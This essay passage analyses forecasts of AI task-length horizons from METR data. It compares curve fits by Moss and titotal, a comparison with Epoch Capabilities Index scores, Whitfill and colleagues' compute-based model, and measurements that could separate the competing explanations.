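Moss made a more recent comparison in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used METR's new suite and AIs up to GPT-5.2, and estimated the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. He then tried linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves for how ability grows with release date. Difficulty in his model rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic curve speeds up, the power-law curve can speed up or slow down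 depending on its exponent, and the saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts are very different. Moss scored each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
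|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates appear to be based on a month of 730 clock hours. Using METR's month of 167 working hours, which is about two doublings shorter, would bring the linear date forward by nine months. Moss also thinks the intervals are too narrow, because he treated METR's task lengths as exact.

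The same results are therefore compatible with both a 125-year horizon in 2029 and growth that stops before one month. However, Moss found no support for subexponential growth that follows a power law. His power-law curve could have slowed down if the data favoured that, but the fitted curve sped up. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date. The data hardly changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start, so they contained practically no information about when, or whether, horizons become infinite.

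A METR researcher objected that the results go back to 2019 and that the best curves over the whole period would probably be the linear one and a power law that speeds up slightly. Moss added the older AIs, and the four curves still scored within about three points of each other, but all of them fit poorly around a bend in the trend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moss wanted to try two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which looked to him like a better fit to METR's original chart, but he didn't run that model. His work therefore doesn't show whether a single change of pace fits the record better than gradual acceleration.

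titotal reached a similar result with METR's early data, which had only 11 points. He fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers. In one, the horizon starts at 9.5 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.6 months, and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The other also starts at 9.5 minutes but has a squared term in its exponent, so growth speeds up without ever making the horizon infinite. On a chart of the past the two are almost indistinguishable. By 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

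As in the example of five models and three difficulty scales, the shape of the forecast comes from the forecaster's choice of curve. More data will eventually rule out some curves. But even if the quadratic curve fits best, that will show only that horizon growth sped up, not that doublings got easier, since growing help from AI systems would produce the same curve.

### A comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index

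Horizons can be compared with another measure of capability instead of with calendar time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the obvious candidate. If AI companies are just progressing faster, both measures should rise faster. If doublings are getting easier, each one should come with a smaller gain in ECI than the last.

| AI | Release | ECI score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
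| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o3, the score rose by 21.3 points and the horizon by 5.1 doublings, or about 4.2 points per doubling. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the score rose by 8.5 points and the horizon by 2.6 doublings, or about 3.3 points per doubling. At face value, the later doublings each needed about a fifth less capability. If equal gains on the index require equal multiples of effective compute, as Lifland expects, this decline corresponds to a d of about 0.94, close to the 0.92 in his forecast.

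The result depends heavily on o3, because its horizon ends one comparison and begins the other. METR's interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes. If the true value is below the central estimate of 121 minutes, the first span contains fewer doublings and the second more, so doublings became easier by more than the central estimates suggest. If it is higher, they became easier by less, or became harder.

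| Horizons used | GPT-4 to o3, points per doubling | o3 to Opus 4.6, points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimates | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| o3 at 74 minutes | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| o3 at 201 minutes | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 at 60.6 hours | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 corrected for errors in task length | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The interval for o3 alone allows values of d from about 0.85 to 1.06, so doublings could show strong easing or could get harder. These ranges somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because METR's intervals allow for a completely different set of tasks, which would often move all the horizons in the same direction and leave the gaps between them intact.

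The last row uses METR's attempt to correct for errors in task length, which hardly changes the 50% horizons of AIs before Claude Opus 4.5 but lowers that of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Lowering that one horizon removes both the easing and the faster pace. The time per doubling from o3 to Opus 4.6 rises from 3.8 months to 5.0, about the same as from GPT-4 to o3. METR is very unsure of the correction and can't rule out either no reduction or one as large as 60%.

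Nguyen and Fithian note that the index comes from the same family of statistical models as their own work but is not tied to anything outside the tests, such as human time. The spacing of its scale is therefore a modelling choice. A one-point gain near 130 need not represent as much capability as a one-point gain near 150, and stretching the upper end of the scale would make the apparent easing disappear. If the index drew on METR's own results, the two measures would also move together partly because they shared data, which would weaken the comparison.

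The index covers many kinds of work, while METR's horizons mostly concern software. If companies shifted their training towards long coding tasks after o3, horizons would have risen more than the index, and points per doubling would have fallen without any doubling becoming easier. There is some evidence of such a mismatch in Nguyen and Fithian's results. They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length below 30 minutes, and three of the five doublings between GPT-4 and o3 were in that range. Those three should have required few index points, yet the period from GPT-4 to o3 took more points per doubling than the next period.

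Some forecasters nevertheless use ECI scores to extrapolate METR's horizons. Naam criticises this practice in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The results depend heavily on how many ECI points correspond to each doubling of the horizon. A further ten points would multiply the horizon by about 5 if each doubling takes 4.2 points, and by about 8 if it takes 3.3.

### Horizons and computing power

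Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compare horizons with compute directly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to how much compute companies spend on experiments. This gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In their model, that is possible only if γ was constant too. Each doubling then takes the same multiple of effective compute, which is the same as d = 1. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so a doubling takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

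The argument depends on the premise that horizon growth was steady. If growth has been faster since 2024, then γ rose or effective compute grew faster, and the model can't be used to tell which without a separate measurement of algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to testing the claim, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so AI help, release delays and new algorithms barely differ within a family, and a longer horizon has to come from more compute. Horizons rose in roughly a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with both on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all the models accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had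 used their compute.

The line flattened slightly at the top, which would mean doublings were getting harder. But the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. The models also date from 2024, when even GPT-4o had a horizon of only about six minutes, so the evidence can't contradict Lifland's view that doublings start getting easier at horizons of weeks or months.

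They mainly examine what happens if compute grows more slowly. Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. When they let γ fall as the flattening suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. They note that if γ instead rises with the horizon, their main estimates overstate the delays.

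To see how large this effect can be, suppose the next doubling takes four months, the goal is ten doublings away, and effective compute grows half as fast after two years.

| Value of d | Time needed without a slowdown | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 28 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 40 months | 16 months |
| 1.08 | 58 months | 34 months |

If each doubling of task length demands less additional skill than the last, AI will complete most of the doublings needed to reach a target horizon before limits on chips and electricity slow progress. A forecaster who expects doublings to get easier therefore has less reason to worry about those limits.

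The model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing researchers' work, because it treats compute as the only constraint on better algorithms. METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption harder to defend. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

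A longer record of horizons will be of limited help. Five doublings from 12 hours would bring the horizon to a little over two working months. They would take 21.5 months at the steady pace Moss estimated, 4.3 months per doubling, or 18.3 months if each took 8% less time than the last. That 3.2-month difference is less than the time one doubling takes, while the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon alone spans 3.5 doublings. Even with better measurements, the dates wouldn't show why growth had sped up.

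Other measurements could, because the explanations predict different things.

| Cause of faster doublings | Effective compute per doubling, with training methods held fixed | Growth of ECI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings get easier | Falls as horizons grow | Unchanged |
| AI systems speed up research | Unchanged | Rises |
| Companies release AIs sooner | Unchanged | Rises until the delay can't shrink further |
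| Training shifts towards long coding tasks | Unchanged | Little change |

The most direct test, described in the middle column, is to repeat the experiment of Whitfill and colleagues with much stronger models. A company would train models of several sizes by the same method and measure their horizons. If a doubling always takes 4.6 times as much compute, going from one hour to one week takes about 3,400 times as much. If d is 0.92, it takes about 900 times as much. An error of one doubling in the week-long horizon could hide that difference. For a one-month horizon the figures are about 80,000 and 6,500, a difference that would be much easier to detect. The smaller models would be cheap, but the largest would have to be at least as capable as the best existing AIs. Only a leading AI company could run this test, and it might not publish the results.

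Timing teams as well as individuals would also test whether horizon growth speeds up because people working alone become slow on large projects, as Cotra's colleague suspected. That is the cause if growth speeds up when horizons are measured in solo time but not when they are measured in team time. The test requires paying whole teams to do long tasks, but not access to a company's models.

Horizons measured on real work would show whether any of this carries over to jobs. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's AIs complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. He attributes this to the messiness of real work. METR's November update offers similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Four months of data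 from one company can't establish a trend, and tasks inside a company may change as its staff hand over harder work. To find out whether doublings are harder to gain on real work, OpenAI would have to give successive AIs the same set of real tasks and compare the growth in their horizons with the growth on METR's suite.
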